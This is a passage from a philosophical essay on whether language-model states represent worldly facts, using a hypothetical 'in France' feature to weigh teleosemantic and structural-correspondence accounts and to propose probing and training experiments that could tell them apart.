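On Papineau's account, F now has a use that succeeds only if the city is in France. F may still help the model predict text and please raters, so its content could depend on all three uses. The content might then be whatever makes all three succeed, as with the kimu's colour vision. The city's being in France helps explain why F succeeds in all three, whereas a writer's or rater's belief has no effect on parcel delivery. This is a fairly good reason to say F has come to represent the city's location, although it is less clear how many parcels that would take.

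### A map inside the model

A model's states might also represent cities partly by being arranged as the cities are, like marks on a map. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that in 2021 Liétard and colleagues used the states of several language models to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries shared a border. The predictions were better than chance and improved with larger models.

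A correspondence like this isn't enough for representation. We can pair Paris, Lyon and Marseille with any three pebbles and find some relation among the pebbles that mirrors the distances between the cities, but the pebbles don't represent the cities. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore adds the condition that the model must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. For example, a model might work out which of two cities is nearer to Paris by comparing the distances between its states. If its answers are right because those distances match the real ones, its states could represent the real cities. Williams concludes that this is a live empirical possibility for text-only models, but not that it has already happened.

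The condition does not specify what counts as success. If the task is to predict text, the arrangement works because it fits what people have written about the cities. But an arrangement can go beyond what anyone has written. Suppose nobody has written which country a village is in, but scattered remarks about roads and rivers place it between two French villages. A model that puts the village in the right part of its arrangement may go into F and be correct, even though it had no sentence to copy and perhaps none of the writers had a belief about which country the village is in.

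This would be better evidence for content about the world than any number of correct answers about Lyon. But on a theory of learned functions, success after training can't explain why the arrangement is there. For success to explain it, the model would have to succeed in this way during training, for instance by predicting the results of a survey it had not yet been trained on.

### Models that see and act

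Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient to connect a model directly with the world. The model CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with captions. If someone labels a photograph of the Belgian town "a street in France", CLIP succeeds by matching the photograph with that caption, so adding pictures does not correct the atlas's mistake. SayCan combines a language model with a robot. The language model breaks an instruction into steps for the robot to carry out, but it learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds, so its states keep whatever contents they had before.

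In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now models whose training couples perception, action and success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. This training combines images and language with data about the robot's own body and sequences of movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the training selects at least some inner states because they help the robot choose actions that have the right results in the world.

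Whether this is so depends on what counts as success in training. Suppose a robot has a state that tracks whether there is a cup in front of it. If the robot learns only to reproduce recorded movements, it succeeds whenever its movement matches the record, even if there is no cup to pick up. An early version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* makes a similar point with an imaginary model that learns from recordings of everything people sense and do. These would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that learning from them would be enough to make the model's states about the world. If the robot also learns from whether it picks up the cup, its state gets the content *there is a cup here* on Papineau's account, for much the same reason that returned parcels can make F about France.

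Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask what has content when a language model works with other programs. Suppose the model looks up the Belgian town in a postal database before it buys the postage. It may get the right answer even though F still occurs. We might then say that F is wrong about the town while the system as a whole is right.

### Telling the answers apart

Researchers often find out what information a network's states carry by using a probe, a small program that learns to read off some property from those states. Goldstein and Levinstein regard successful probes as compelling evidence that language models carry information about the world. But a probe that learned from F which cities are in France would also have learned which cities people believe are in France, because the two almost always coincide. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test cases where they differ, like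 Geneva and the Belgian town.

Even these cases alone wouldn't settle the matter. If F occurs in response to the Belgian town, this could be a correct response to what people believe or a mistake about where the town is. To decide between them, we need to know what kept F in place during training, which researchers can investigate by training several copies of a model in different ways.

To test whether F is about co-occurrence, they could remove from the training data every passage in which the name of a French city appears near "France" or "French", but keep the mentions of postcodes, rivers and mayors. If F no longer developed, this would favour the view that it is about co-occurrence. If F still developed and then failed to respond to Geneva, that view would be less plausible.

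The view that fine-tuning redirects content towards beliefs predicts that raters' mistakes will affect F. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model, one with raters who think that a certain town is in France and the other with raters who know that it isn't. If F responded to the town in only the first copy, this would show that the raters' beliefs help to control F. Researchers could also test whether the model has a separate state for popular opinion. People often write sentences like "many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it is Canberra", so even a model trained only on text could learn to distinguish what is commonly believed from what better-informed writers say. If F matched what the better-informed writers say, it wouldn't represent what most people believe, though it might still represent what experts believe.

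The returned parcels would test whether F has content about the world. If the model stopped buying French postage for the Belgian town and also started saying that the town is in Belgium, this would suggest that the failed deliveries had changed F itself. But if the model changed only the postage and F still occurred, the model would have learned a separate rule about parcels, and the deliveries would give no reason to think that F was about the town's location.

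Testing Williams's proposal requires a different experiment, in which researchers change how the states are arranged. For example, they could swap the state for Lyon with the state for Lille and ask the model which city is nearer to Marseille. If the model answered as though the cities had changed places, it would be using the arrangement. If its answers stayed the same, the correspondence with the map would not explain its success.

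These tests compare contents that we can easily put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions of success are so unlike ours. Suppose that F responded to Geneva and to every city in France except those in Corsica. Researchers would probably still label it "in France" and count Geneva and Corsica as errors. But if this exact pattern of responses had helped the model during training, those responses might not be errors, and the label would be wrong.
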